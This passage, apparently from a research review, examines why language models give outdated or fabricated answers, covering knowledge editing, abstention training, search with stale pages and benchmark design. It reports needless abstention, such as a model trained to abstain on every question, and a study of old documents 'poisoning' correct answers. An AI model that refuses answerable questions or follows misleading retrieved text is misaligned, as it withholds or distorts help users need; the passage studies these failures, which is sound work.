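Earlier studies had mostly used invented facts. Mousavi and colleagues used real facts for which each model had given an outdated answer. Their score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on the original questions and on reworded ones:

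| Model | Outdated facts | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54 | 17% | 33% | 4% | 49% |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11% | 83% | 0% | 97% |
| Llama-2 Chat | 48 | 4% | 77% | 36% | 18% |

A fourth model, Mistral Instruct, produced no meaningful text after ROME or MEMIT changed its weights, but IKE scored 92% on it. IKE had an advantage because the researchers supplied the correct fact with each question.

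The harmonic mean hides how much the wording matters. On GPT-J, MEMIT had a mean of 83% but succeeded on 71% of the reworded questions. Together, these figures imply that it corrected the answers to nearly all the original questions, but someone who phrases a question differently could still get a wrong answer.

These models are now old, but the problems have persisted. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, built a benchmark of changing real-world facts and found that earlier methods hardly achieved balanced performance on it. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, applied edits one after another, as a developer would have to do to keep a model up to date, and found that most methods that change weights collapsed.

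The table shows their results for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. SCR, the last method, looks up new facts in a text store instead of changing the model's weights.

| Method | Edited facts | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions | Questions that follow from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
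| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

Ren and colleagues define the score for unrelated questions as agreement with the unedited model, so the unedited model should score 100. It scores 15.5, which suggests that the reported scores measure accuracy instead. If so, the model answered only about half as many unrelated questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit, the most stable of the weight-changing methods.

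They explain the damage by how a model's hidden state varies. It varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so they measure

relative change = change caused by the edit / typical variation in that direction

A change of 0.01 is negligible where the typical variation is 10, but it is ten times the typical variation where that is 0.001. Repeated edits can add up. Ren and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence is mixed. Larger relative changes were associated with less reliable edits for ROME (a correlation of −0.86), but they found no significant relationship for AlphaEdit.

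An edit can also replace an outdated answer with a fabrication. Some edited reasoning models went back to the old fact in their step-by-step reasoning, while others made up plausible explanations to keep their reasoning coherent. Ren and colleagues describe such cases but do not report how common they are.

### Rewarding abstention

Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing. Training can use rewards to discourage guessing. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

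Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know". As in penalty scoring, these rewards set a confidence threshold. If *q* is the probability of being correct, answering pays only if

*q* > (1 + *r*)/2

With *r* = 0.3, the threshold is 65%. These are the results for Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

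| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, must answer | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Untrained, may abstain | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained, *r* = −0.25 | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Trained, *r* = 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Trained, *r* = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

With the highest reward, wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but the model also gave far fewer correct answers. Compared with the untrained model that could abstain, its rate of wrong answers was 17.0 points lower and its rate of correct answers 17.4 points lower. The model still abstained somewhat selectively, since its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 71% to 82%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

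The same reward worked for Qwen but made the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstain on every question. Granite originally got 46.8% right, so always answering would earn it −0.06 points on average, less than the 0.3 for always abstaining. Qwen would earn more by always answering (0.35) than by always abstaining.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. The reward is 1 if a second model finds no contradiction between the reply and a stored set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets the same reward as a correct answer. To keep the model from always abstaining, the training also penalizes it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

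On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, this reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%. The model abstained on 55.2% of the questions and answered 18.0% correctly, compared with about 20% before training. When it had to guess, its accuracy was almost the same as before (20.6% against 20.2%), so the training had changed when it answered rather than its factual knowledge. The model lost far fewer correct answers for each wrong answer avoided than on MedMCQA, partly because most of its original PopQA answers were wrong.

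Developers now use such rewards to train large models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Before this training, Beam reasoned its way to a wrong answer on 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained after briefer reasoning. After the training, it did so on 12%. Reflection AI states that the training adds no new facts.

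Training a model to abstain can also make it much less useful. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 7B, a model fine-tuned to abstain when the documents it receives lack the answer. The model abstained on 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0%, but attempted only 42.7% of answerable ones. Attempts dropped partly because the model was trained to depend on the documents, while the benchmark also accepted answers from the model's own knowledge.

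### Why outdated answers may survive

A model can give fewer wrong answers without giving fewer outdated ones. Under Beam's rewards, answering is the better choice whenever the model is more than 50% confident. If it is 90% confident in the outdated answer "Juventus", it will keep giving that answer.

The training method itself may also ignore such answers. Beam's training, like that of Jha and of Chen, compares each reply with the others to the same question:

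advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If all 16 replies to a question are "Juventus", they all earn the same reward, so the model has no better reply to learn from. Reflection AI discards such questions. It also excludes time-sensitive questions from abstention training. Beam's training still partly addresses the problem, because at an earlier stage the company removed example replies that guessed at time-sensitive facts.

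Including such questions would help only if the answer key were current. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) defines a question as "unknown" if the original model answers it incorrectly. If the model answered "Juventus" to the Ronaldo question, the question would count as unknown under a current key, and the model should abstain. Under a key from 2020, it would count as known, and training would aim to preserve the answer. The stored web pages used by Chen and colleagues pose the same risk, because an old page will not contradict an old answer.

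No published study seems to count outdated and fabricated answers separately before and after abstention training. The closest is *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025). Part of it uses FreshQA questions whose answers changed after the models' cutoffs, so a model without search should abstain. More accurate models tended to abstain less on these questions. But Kirichenko and colleagues did not test abstention rewards, and their abstention score does not show whether the answers that models did give were outdated or invented.

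Tülu 3, an open model, generally became better at abstaining during its first two stages of training, then worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results. This is consistent with the argument about guessing, but it doesn't show how rewarding abstention would affect outdated answers.

Models often recognise events that they cannot know about. *TiEBe* (2025) found that refusals rose sharply for most models on events from 2023 to 2025, around and after their cutoffs. "Which club does Ronaldo play for?" contains no such clue, because the question is the same whether or not he has moved. Training on time-related questions might help, but the benefit may be limited. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to outperform GPT-4o on time-related questions that sometimes had no valid answer, but the skill transferred poorly to other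 domains.

### Asking the model to be careful

Prompting takes fewer resources than training. The Vietnamese tests showed that including a date in the question can get a model to give a newer answer that it has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often, but they doubted that it would improve the models' reasoning about uncertainty.

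An early experiment in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests that such a prompt does little against outdated facts. The researchers gave a model short statements to answer from and encouraged it to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure. These are the results for 74 questions whose answers had changed:

| Statements supplied | Correct | "UNKNOWN" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest fact and three unrelated ones | 39 | 34 | 1 |
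| Latest fact, old fact and two unrelated ones | 9 | 38 | 27 |

When the old fact was added, the model gave 30 fewer correct answers but abstained only four more times. The last column may include synonyms of the correct answer, so some of the 27 replies may not be outdated. The researchers stopped using this prompt because the many abstentions obscured how often the model chose the old fact. The experiment tested facts given in the prompt, so a model recalling facts from its weights may behave differently.

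### Old and new German law

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, studied two opposite failures in legal answers. In post-cutoff staleness, a model applies a rule that the legislature has since replaced. In recency bias, it applies a newer rule to a case that the older one governs.

In one question, for example, a tenant emails an objection to an eviction notice in February 2025. German law has accepted emailed objections since 1 January 2025, but a model with older knowledge may answer that a signed letter is required. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. This was unlawful then, but the law has allowed it since August 2017.

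A language model wrote the benchmark's 312 questions, and legal experts checked them. Of these, 115 test for answers that are outdated because of changes after the training cutoff. The other 197 require an older rule, and 84 of those involve several provisions.

Prior and colleagues tried the same two remedies for both failures. One was web search. The other extracted the date from the question and supplied only provisions in force on that date, using two different methods to find the relevant ones. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks for the legal outcome, with a range where the two methods differed:

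| Question type | Model | No documents | Web search | Provisions filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed after the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 | 47 | 83 |
| Changed after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 | 63 | 83–87 |
| Older rule, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 |
| Older rule, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79–81 |
| Older rule, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 44–50 |
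| Older rule, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 | 39 | 57–62 |
| Older rule, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 | 64 | 74–79 |
| Older rule, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27 | 30 | 39–45 |

Filtering by date helped in every case. Web search was less reliable and did better on recent cases than on older ones. In a smaller test, removing the date filter lowered accuracy substantially. A language model graded the answers, but its grades agreed well with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

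The results without documents also show the limits of a cautious prompt. The researchers told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient. They provided no texts in this setting, so a model that followed the instruction literally would have refused every question. On the 115 questions about recent changes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times and ChatGPT-5.1 never did.

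ChatGPT-5.1's 40% overstates its knowledge, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that it could have guessed. None of its answers received full marks for reasoning. Prior and colleagues conclude that the models mostly applied outdated rules with confidence. That is plausible, but they did not count outdated rules separately from invented ones. Few answers received full marks for identifying the relevant provisions either, so some of the errors may be unrelated to outdated rules.

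Newer training data would not solve recency bias, since a lawyer may need both the old and new versions of a rule. Editing the model could make the bias worse by overwriting the old version.

### Which remedy for which failure

In the table, E marks a cell that rests on experiments and I marks one that rests on inference.

| Failure | Cause | Remedy likely to help | Remedy likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
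| Outdated answer, newer one not learned | Training data end too early or barely mention the change (I) | Newer training data (E) | A date in the question (E) |
| Outdated answer, newer one also learned | Much more text supports the old answer (I) | A date in the question (E) | Newer training data alone (E); abstention rewards (I) |
| Fabricated answer | The model lacks the fact and guesses (I) | Abstention rewards (E for wrong answers overall, I for fabricated ones) | Editing, which covers only listed facts (I) |
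| Wrong answer to a question the model can answer | The prompt leads the model astray (E) | An instruction to be factual, for some errors (E) | Newer training data (I) |
| Needless abstention | The abstention reward is too high for the model (E) | A lower reward (E) | Further training to abstain (I) |
| Current rule applied to an older case | The model ignores the date of the case (I) | Documents filtered by date (E) | Newer training data or editing (I) |

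## Search as a cure and a source of outdated answers

The date filter for German law worked because someone had recorded when each provision applied. Most web pages don't have such a record. A search engine can supply a fact from after a model's cutoff, but it can also return an outdated page, such as a 2019 article that describes Ronaldo as a Juventus player.

Suppose a model with web search is asked in December 2026 which club Ronaldo plays for, and it answers "Juventus". The error could have arisen at any of four points:

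| What happened | Likely origin of "Juventus" | What a log of the search would contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not search | Its memory | No query |
| The search returned only old pages | A page | Old pages |
| The search returned old and new pages, and the model followed an old one | A page, perhaps backed by memory | Both kinds of page |
| The search returned a current page, and the model did not use it | Its memory | A current page |

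The reply is the same in every row, so a benchmark that stores only replies can't show whether an outdated answer came from the model's memory or from a page it retrieved. Newer training data would do little to fix answers that come from an outdated page.

### Whether the model searches at all

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, gave four models with built-in web search 288 questions about facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs. The current version reports tests from August 2026. The questions are short and in the present tense, like "Who is the company's current chief executive?" The prompts included no instruction to search, and each model could search at most twice per question.

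| Model | Searched | Correct | Wrong answers given without searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 36 of 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 26 of 113 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 23 of 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 18 of 97 |

The last column follows from Kale's other figures. The models usually searched, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong. Those answers make up 19% to 40% of errors, depending on the model. Many were probably outdated, but Kale did not separate outdated answers from other errors.

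Kale also tried a system that sent every question to Google, had the same model summarize the titles and extracts of the top two results, and let the model answer from that summary. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 91%. Some of the gain may come from Google itself, because the built-in tools use other search systems. The questions also suited this method, since Kale had chosen ones that the first one or two results of an ordinary search should answer.

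Searching can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it already knows the right one. On 783 questions about older, fixed facts, searching corrected 246 of GPT-5-mini's wrong answers but made 26 of its right answers wrong. In one of Kale's examples, a model looked up who was president of Mozambique in 1996. It found a newspaper article from 1975 and named Samora Machel, the country's first president, instead of Joaquim Chissano.

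### Old pages in the results

Search engines often rank pages by how well their words match the query, and an old page can match just as well as a new one. In *HOH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 to find sentences whose facts had changed. For each change, a language model wrote a question with a current answer and an outdated one, and the benchmark stores a supporting sentence for each answer. One question is which team the basketball player Russell Westbrook plays for. The current answer is the Denver Nuggets, and the outdated one is the Los Angeles Clippers.

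The benchmark has 96,124 questions and a search engine covering 219,463 documents, including old versions of the articles. An ordinary keyword search put a current document among the top five results for 87.1% of the questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Lowering the scores of older documents reduced the outdated share to 49.5%, but it also reduced the current share to 70.2%, probably because newer articles on other subjects outranked some of the documents that held the answer.

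If a search returns only an old page, the model may be worse off than with no page. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, studied models that already knew the current answer. They collected 317 reversals of official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They asked each question without a document, kept the ones the model got right, and asked those again with one outdated document in the prompt. Then

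poisoning rate = answers that became wrong / answers that were right without the document

On the medical questions, a document shown with a neutral heading and its year overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Telling the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the rates to 75% and 66%. When given the current document and the same kind of instruction, each of six open models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions.

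In the paper's tests of four open models on four subjects, poisoning ranged from 17% to 91%, but the prompt told the model to follow the document and called it the most current one. A model that complied had followed its instructions and relied on a false label. The neutral rates of 30% and 37% are better evidence about ordinary search. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, but Ahmed and colleagues report no neutral result for comparison.

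"Poisoned" answers include unclear ones as well as outdated ones, but in one breakdown, 33 of Qwen's 36 poisoned answers and 32 of Llama's 35 repeated the old recommendation. The models had given the current answer to these questions without the document. BoolQ's old passages probably pulled models towards outdated answers in the same way.

### Old and new pages together

A search often returns both versions of a fact. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on 10,000 of their questions. The prompt included today's date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the latest information. Each cell below lists the percentages of correct and wrong answers, and in the remaining cases the model said it was unsure:

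| Passages supplied | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Current, plus one on a similar subject | 93.2 / 4.1 | 79.8 / 3.5 |
| Current and outdated, most relevant first | 83.0 / 10.1 | 55.6 / 21.7 |
| Current and outdated, newest first | 90.1 / 6.2 | 42.1 / 34.3 |
| Current and outdated, newest last | 75.1 / 14.0 | 70.0 / 8.5 |

A single outdated passage harmed answers far more than a single off-topic one, even though the prompt contained enough information to choose between the outdated and current versions. The order of the passages also mattered, with Llama doing best when the newest came first and Qwen when it came last. Tuning the order for one model could therefore make the other perform much worse.

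These scores count every wrong answer as "harmful", whether it repeats the outdated passage or comes from somewhere else. The benchmark stores the outdated answer to every question, so outdated answers could be counted separately without new data. Errors rise when an outdated passage replaces an off-subject one, which suggests that most of the additional errors are outdated answers. The small models in *ViAdminShift* also gave more outdated answers when an old passage accompanied the current one.

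Newer models seem to cope better. Hu and colleagues used their 144 questions to build fixed sets of pages, each containing the evidence for the correct answer and up to 20 misleading pages. These are the results for GPT-5.4-mini with a high reasoning setting:

| Pages supplied with the correct evidence | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 70.8% |
| Outdated pages | 64.6% |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a similar question | 55.6% |
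| The same mix, plus falsified pages, with web addresses visible | 43.1% |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

A page that answers a similar question might give a figure for the United States when the question is about the whole world. Such a page may be accurate and newer than the correct one, so choosing the latest page doesn't help. The falsified pages either contain an invented fact or present old information under a new date.

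GPT-5.4-mini lost about six points when researchers added as many as 20 outdated pages, whereas Llama 3.1 70B lost about ten with a single outdated passage. The two tests used different models and different kinds of pages. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their outdated passages are mostly earlier versions of the same article, which makes them unusually similar to the current ones. Hu and colleagues used separate web pages, and their models relied heavily on the dates. When the researchers swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

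This makes republished news especially hazardous, because an old claim with a new date looks like an update. The last two rows of the table can't show how large the hazard is, since they mix republished claims with invented ones and report only overall accuracy. A model misled by a republished claim gives an outdated answer, while a model misled by an invented claim gives an unmatched answer that it didn't make up.

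### A current page that the model does not use

Sometimes the current answer is in the search results and the model still gives the old one. In another of Kale's examples, a model was asked where the latest Summer Olympics had taken place. It retrieved Wikipedia's list of host cities, which includes Paris in 2024, but answered Tokyo.

A model with search may still give an outdated answer because it never opened the pages it found. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested a commercial model with its own web search and six open configurations with controlled search results, using facts that had changed after the models' cutoffs. The models often answered from snippets, the short extracts in a list of results, and this was associated with more outdated answers and with citations that did not support the reply.

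That is a correlation, and snippets are sometimes enough. Kale's Google system used only titles and snippets and was right at least 85% of the time. However, its questions were simple, and snippets are more likely to omit the necessary detail for harder questions.

A model may still give an outdated answer after reading the retrieved evidence. Walters and colleagues also examined the models' internal predictions layer by layer and found that the evidence sometimes influenced those predictions, yet the final answer was still the outdated one. A log that lists only search results would not distinguish these cases from ones where the model never read the evidence, so it also has to record which pages the model opened.

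### Which stage fails most often

Kale and two annotators classified a sample of errors in which the model had searched, including 75 per model for the changed facts. Badly worded queries accounted for 39% to 47% of these errors, poor sources for 40% to 53%, and misuse of good evidence for 7% to 16%. The figures are rough, since GPT-5's three shares add up to 107%. "Poor sources" also combines outdated pages with unreliable and incomplete ones, so its share does not show how many errors came from outdated pages.

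Hu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a more elaborate method. For each failure, their program

1. checks whether the search returned the pages with the answer, or others with the same information;
2. if it did not, judges whether the queries were reasonable, to separate a bad query from a bad search result;
3. asks the question again with only the correct pages, and records an "interpretation" failure if the model is still wrong;
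4. otherwise adds the pages from the original search, and records a "distraction" failure if the model now gets it wrong.

If the original search missed the answer, the program supplies the missing pages and the last two steps still take place. One error can therefore have a label for the search and another for the use of evidence. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the reviewed failures involved the use of evidence and 27.8% involved the search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 100% and 23.1%. These percentages and the accompanying significance tests imply small samples of 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini.

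The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Kale gave each error a single label, so if a search missed the answer, nobody tested whether the model would have used it properly. Kale also used simple lookup questions, whereas Hu and colleagues' questions often require several steps. Of their 144 questions, 64 come from a benchmark whose writers revised each question until leading models kept failing. A simple question is easy to answer once the search finds the right page, so most of the remaining errors will come from the search. Neither breakdown should be applied to search in general, and neither counts outdated answers separately.

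The choice of search engine can matter as much as the model, so a score for "GPT-5.4 with search" means little without the name of the search tool. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of these questions correctly with OpenAI's own search and 48.6% with no search. With Tavily, an outside search service, it answered 41.0% correctly, which is worse than with no search.

Outsiders cannot make this diagnosis for some products. Gemini's built-in search does not reveal its results, so Hu and colleagues connected Gemini to OpenAI's search for this analysis. Their breakdown describes a combination that few Gemini users would encounter. Even a list of web addresses may not be enough, because a page can change before anyone checks it. Saving the text the model received avoids this problem.

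A trade publication's test of consumer assistants shows why such records matter. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports on 15 assistants that answered 50 questions in German and English in July 2026. The answers to 44 questions had recently changed, and the other six served as controls. The assistants gave 242 "outdated or wrong" answers about the changed facts and never reported a change that had not happened. Microsoft's Copilot had the most errors, 52 in 100 answers, although it visibly searched the web. It is impossible to tell from the published answers whether its errors came from old pages or from its memory.

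The headline also describes every error as a missed change. One of the 242 was a German tax allowance of €12,816, which matches neither the 2025 nor the 2026 amount. The author describes the counts as directional, and the finding of no invented changes is based on only six facts. It is fair to conclude that old answers were common in these products, but the results don't rule out invented ones.

### The cost of preferring recent pages

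If old pages cause outdated answers, the obvious remedy is to put the newest pages first. *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 130 software changes, such as a new value for a setting. The system stored all 130 old statements, then all 130 new ones, with nothing in the text showing which were new. A small model then answered a question about each current value.

| How the system chose statements | Correct | Outdated | Questions attempted |
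|---|---|---|---|
| By similarity to the question | 61.5% | 36.1% | 130 |
| Newest first | 50.8% | 0.8% | 72 |
| By tracking each fact and retiring its old value | 98.5% | 0% | 129 |

Sorting by date nearly eliminated outdated answers, but the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions and got fewer right overall. Yadav attributes the drop to the newest statements, which were often about other settings and displaced the relevant one. HoH's search engine probably lost current documents for the same reason when it penalized older ones.

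Sorting by date would look like a great success in a report that gave only the outdated rate. Accuracy on attempted questions would also look excellent, because about 66 of the 72 attempted answers were correct. Neither figure shows the drawback, which is that the model did not answer 58 questions.

Abstention can also hide outdated answers in ordinary search. An earlier study, Yadav's *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), tested a system that retrieved statements by similarity on questions about four sets of software changes. The system gave outdated answers to 5% to 30% of the questions when it could decline to answer, and to 15% to 40% when it had to answer. For renamed functions, the rate rose from 10% to 40%. The system had the same information in both tests, so the rates in the first were lower partly because it could decline.

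The third method in the table keeps one current value for each fact and replaces it when a different value arrives. Yadav then added the 130 old statements again at the end, as if the system had reread old files. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8% because the system treated each old value as an update. A rule against restoring a value that had been replaced brought accuracy back to 97.7%.

But that rule fails when a fact really changes back. Suppose a system reads that Ronaldo plays for Manchester United, then for Juventus, and then for Manchester United again. In 2020, the last statement could only have come from an old article, but in late 2021 it was true because he had rejoined the club. The names and their order are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only that information can be right both times. The system needs evidence that the last statement reports a new transfer.

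The impossibility argument holds regardless of the experiment's results, but the percentages come from limited evidence. Yadav's company develops the fact-tracking system, a 7-billion-parameter model generated the answers in single runs, and the rule against restoring old values was tested on the same cases that had revealed the problem.

Ahmed and colleagues tried a milder preference for recent documents, giving recency and similarity to the question equal weight. When the dates were correct, this reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B on legal questions, the rate fell from 64% to 54%. When the dates were incorrect, the system never chose the current document.

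A publication date also leaves out the most useful information, which is when the content stopped being true. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different evaluation dates, one before the rule in it was replaced and one after. Given only the dates, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B chose the old answer just 12 and 14 percentage points less often, respectively, with the later evaluation date. When the prompt also stated when the rule stopped applying, the difference rose to between 94 and 100 points.

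That result shows that large models can act on an expiry date. However, the models had only two answers to choose from, so rejecting the old answer left them with the current one. In an open search, a model that recognizes an expired page still has to find the current answer.

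## Designing a benchmark that reports the categories separately

Counting outdated answers separately requires a timeline of the correct answers to each question, and such timelines are public for many facts. Yet developers and leaderboards usually report only how often a model is right, is wrong or declines to answer.

### What developers and leaderboards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. On factual questions without search, the new model abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. The summary of these results doesn't indicate whether the extra errors were outdated or hallucinated.

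*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, explains that graders mark each answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. The net score is the share correct minus the share incorrect. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, 60.1% of the model's answers were correct and 12.9% were uncertain. That leaves 27% incorrect, for a net score of about 33.

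According to Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, OpenAI reported that a grading model with web access found 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims incorrect and a major error in 5.8% of its responses. A grader that can search the web should catch many outdated claims, but both rates count outdated and invented claims together.

For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), however, the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complain that the card gives "barely any details" about the internal hallucination benchmark and omits the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how precise the hallucination rate is.

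SimpleQA Verified, built by Google's researchers, has no grade for outdated answers and hardly needs one, because the correct answers to its questions never change. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard, run by Jackson and colleagues, counts outdated answers as incorrect. *ViAdminShift* and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of voting information count them separately, so doing this is practical for a single subject.

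### Four groups of questions

The design below is for models without search. Testing a model with search would require the same labels plus a saved copy of the pages it retrieved. The examples in the table are for a model with training data up to December 2024 and an evaluation date of 5 December 2026.

| Group | Example | Possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never changing | In which city was Ronaldo born? (Funchal) | Unmatched |
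| Changed before the cutoff | Which club does Ronaldo play for? (Al-Nassr since 2023) | Outdated or unmatched |
| Changed after the cutoff | Which province is Hòa Hiệp commune in? (Ho Chi Minh City since July 2025) | Outdated or unmatched |
| Could have changed but did not | Which province is Mù Cả commune in? (Lai Châu before and after the reform) | Unmatched |

A question's group depends on the model's training cutoff. For a model with data up to 2020, Ronaldo's club is a fact that changed after the cutoff. If a fact has changed more than once, its latest change determines the group. Facts that "could have changed but did not" are of a type that can change, but their answer has stayed the same for the whole timeline, for example since 2010.

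*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions in a similar way. It compares copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024, with the middle date as the cutoff. "Stable" facts stayed the same throughout, "evolved" facts changed, and "uncharted" facts are new since the cutoff. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 31.6% of the simple stable questions correctly, but only 7.0% of the evolved ones. Counting outdated answers raises the second figure to 24.6%, so about 18% of its answers to these questions were outdated.

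The evolved group can include changes from both before and after the cutoff, but the model could have learned only the earlier ones. Evolved facts also have better-known subjects, whose Wikipedia pages averaged 42,808 views, compared with 16,306 for stable facts. A better design would separate the changes by date and match the groups on page views and type of fact.

Matching is especially useful for the last two groups in the table. Without search, a model can't tell a fact that changed after its cutoff from one that could have changed but didn't, so it should abstain and hedge about equally often on both, and less often on facts that never change.

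The outdated rate for facts that changed after the model's cutoff should be close to the accuracy on matched facts that stayed the same, because both measure how often the model gives the answer that was correct at its cutoff. Unless it abstains, a well-informed model will therefore give more outdated answers about recent changes than a poorly informed one, so a high outdated rate on these facts is evidence of too little caution rather than too little knowledge.

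### What to store with each question

Each item needs more than a question and a reference answer:

- the plain question, and a version that begins with "As of" and the evaluation date;
- the answer timeline, with aliases, start and end dates, and a source for each date;
- the evaluation date, and the date when someone last checked the timeline;
- a rough count of plausible answers, because a guess can match a former answer by accident.

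Each question should have only one correct answer at a time. TDBench (Kim et al.) selects suitable facts with a database rule called a temporal functional dependency, which requires that some fields determine a single value at any moment, although the value can change later. For example, country and role determine a name, because Brazil has only one president at a time. A player's name does not determine a team, because a footballer can belong to a club and a national side at once, so the question has to ask for the club specifically. A program can check whether the data follow the rule by looking for different values with overlapping dates.

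The model should write its own answer rather than choose from a list. *AntiLeakBench* also has a multiple-choice version with four options: the current answer, the outdated one, an unrelated one and "Unknown". This makes marking easy, but it shows the model the current answer. *ViAdminShift* cites another benchmark, evolveQA, on which models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to write their own.

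### Labelling a reply

The grader applies the first rule that fits:

1. If the reply is empty or another model wrote it, label it invalid.
2. If the model refuses because of a policy, label it a policy refusal.
3. If the reply does not commit to an answer, label it an abstention.
4. If the answer is the one on the timeline at the evaluation date, label it correct.
5. If it is a former answer, label it outdated.
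6. Otherwise, label it unmatched, and have a person check for a missing alias or a gap in the timeline.

The grader also records whether each answer is hedged, whichever category it falls into. It would label "Juventus, but he may have moved since" as outdated and hedged, so readers can decide how much credit the warning deserves.

The first two rules deal with a problem that evaluators ran into in 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards flagged some test prompts for Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered those prompts instead, and Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. The developer interface returned refusals for the same prompts. Evaluators handled these cases differently, so their scores for the same model were not strictly comparable.

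A grading program has to check for abstention before it searches for the correct name. In one of the grading examples by Jackson and colleagues, a model answers that it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but under their rules the reply counts as not attempted. A program that searched for the correct name first would give the model a point.

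Replies that name both the old and the new answer need a rule too. The program in *ViAdminShift* classifies them by the name that comes first. Two native speakers who labelled a sample disagreed with the program on about a third of the replies that began with the old province, because in those cases the reply later gave the new province as its answer. The grader should therefore use the answer that the reply presents as current, wherever it appears.

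### Asking again with a date

The benchmark then repeats each question that received an outdated or unmatched answer, with the evaluation date added. If the model now gives the current answer, it had probably learned the new fact but ranked the old one above it. If it does not, the model may not have learned the new fact, or adding the date may not have been enough to make the model produce it.

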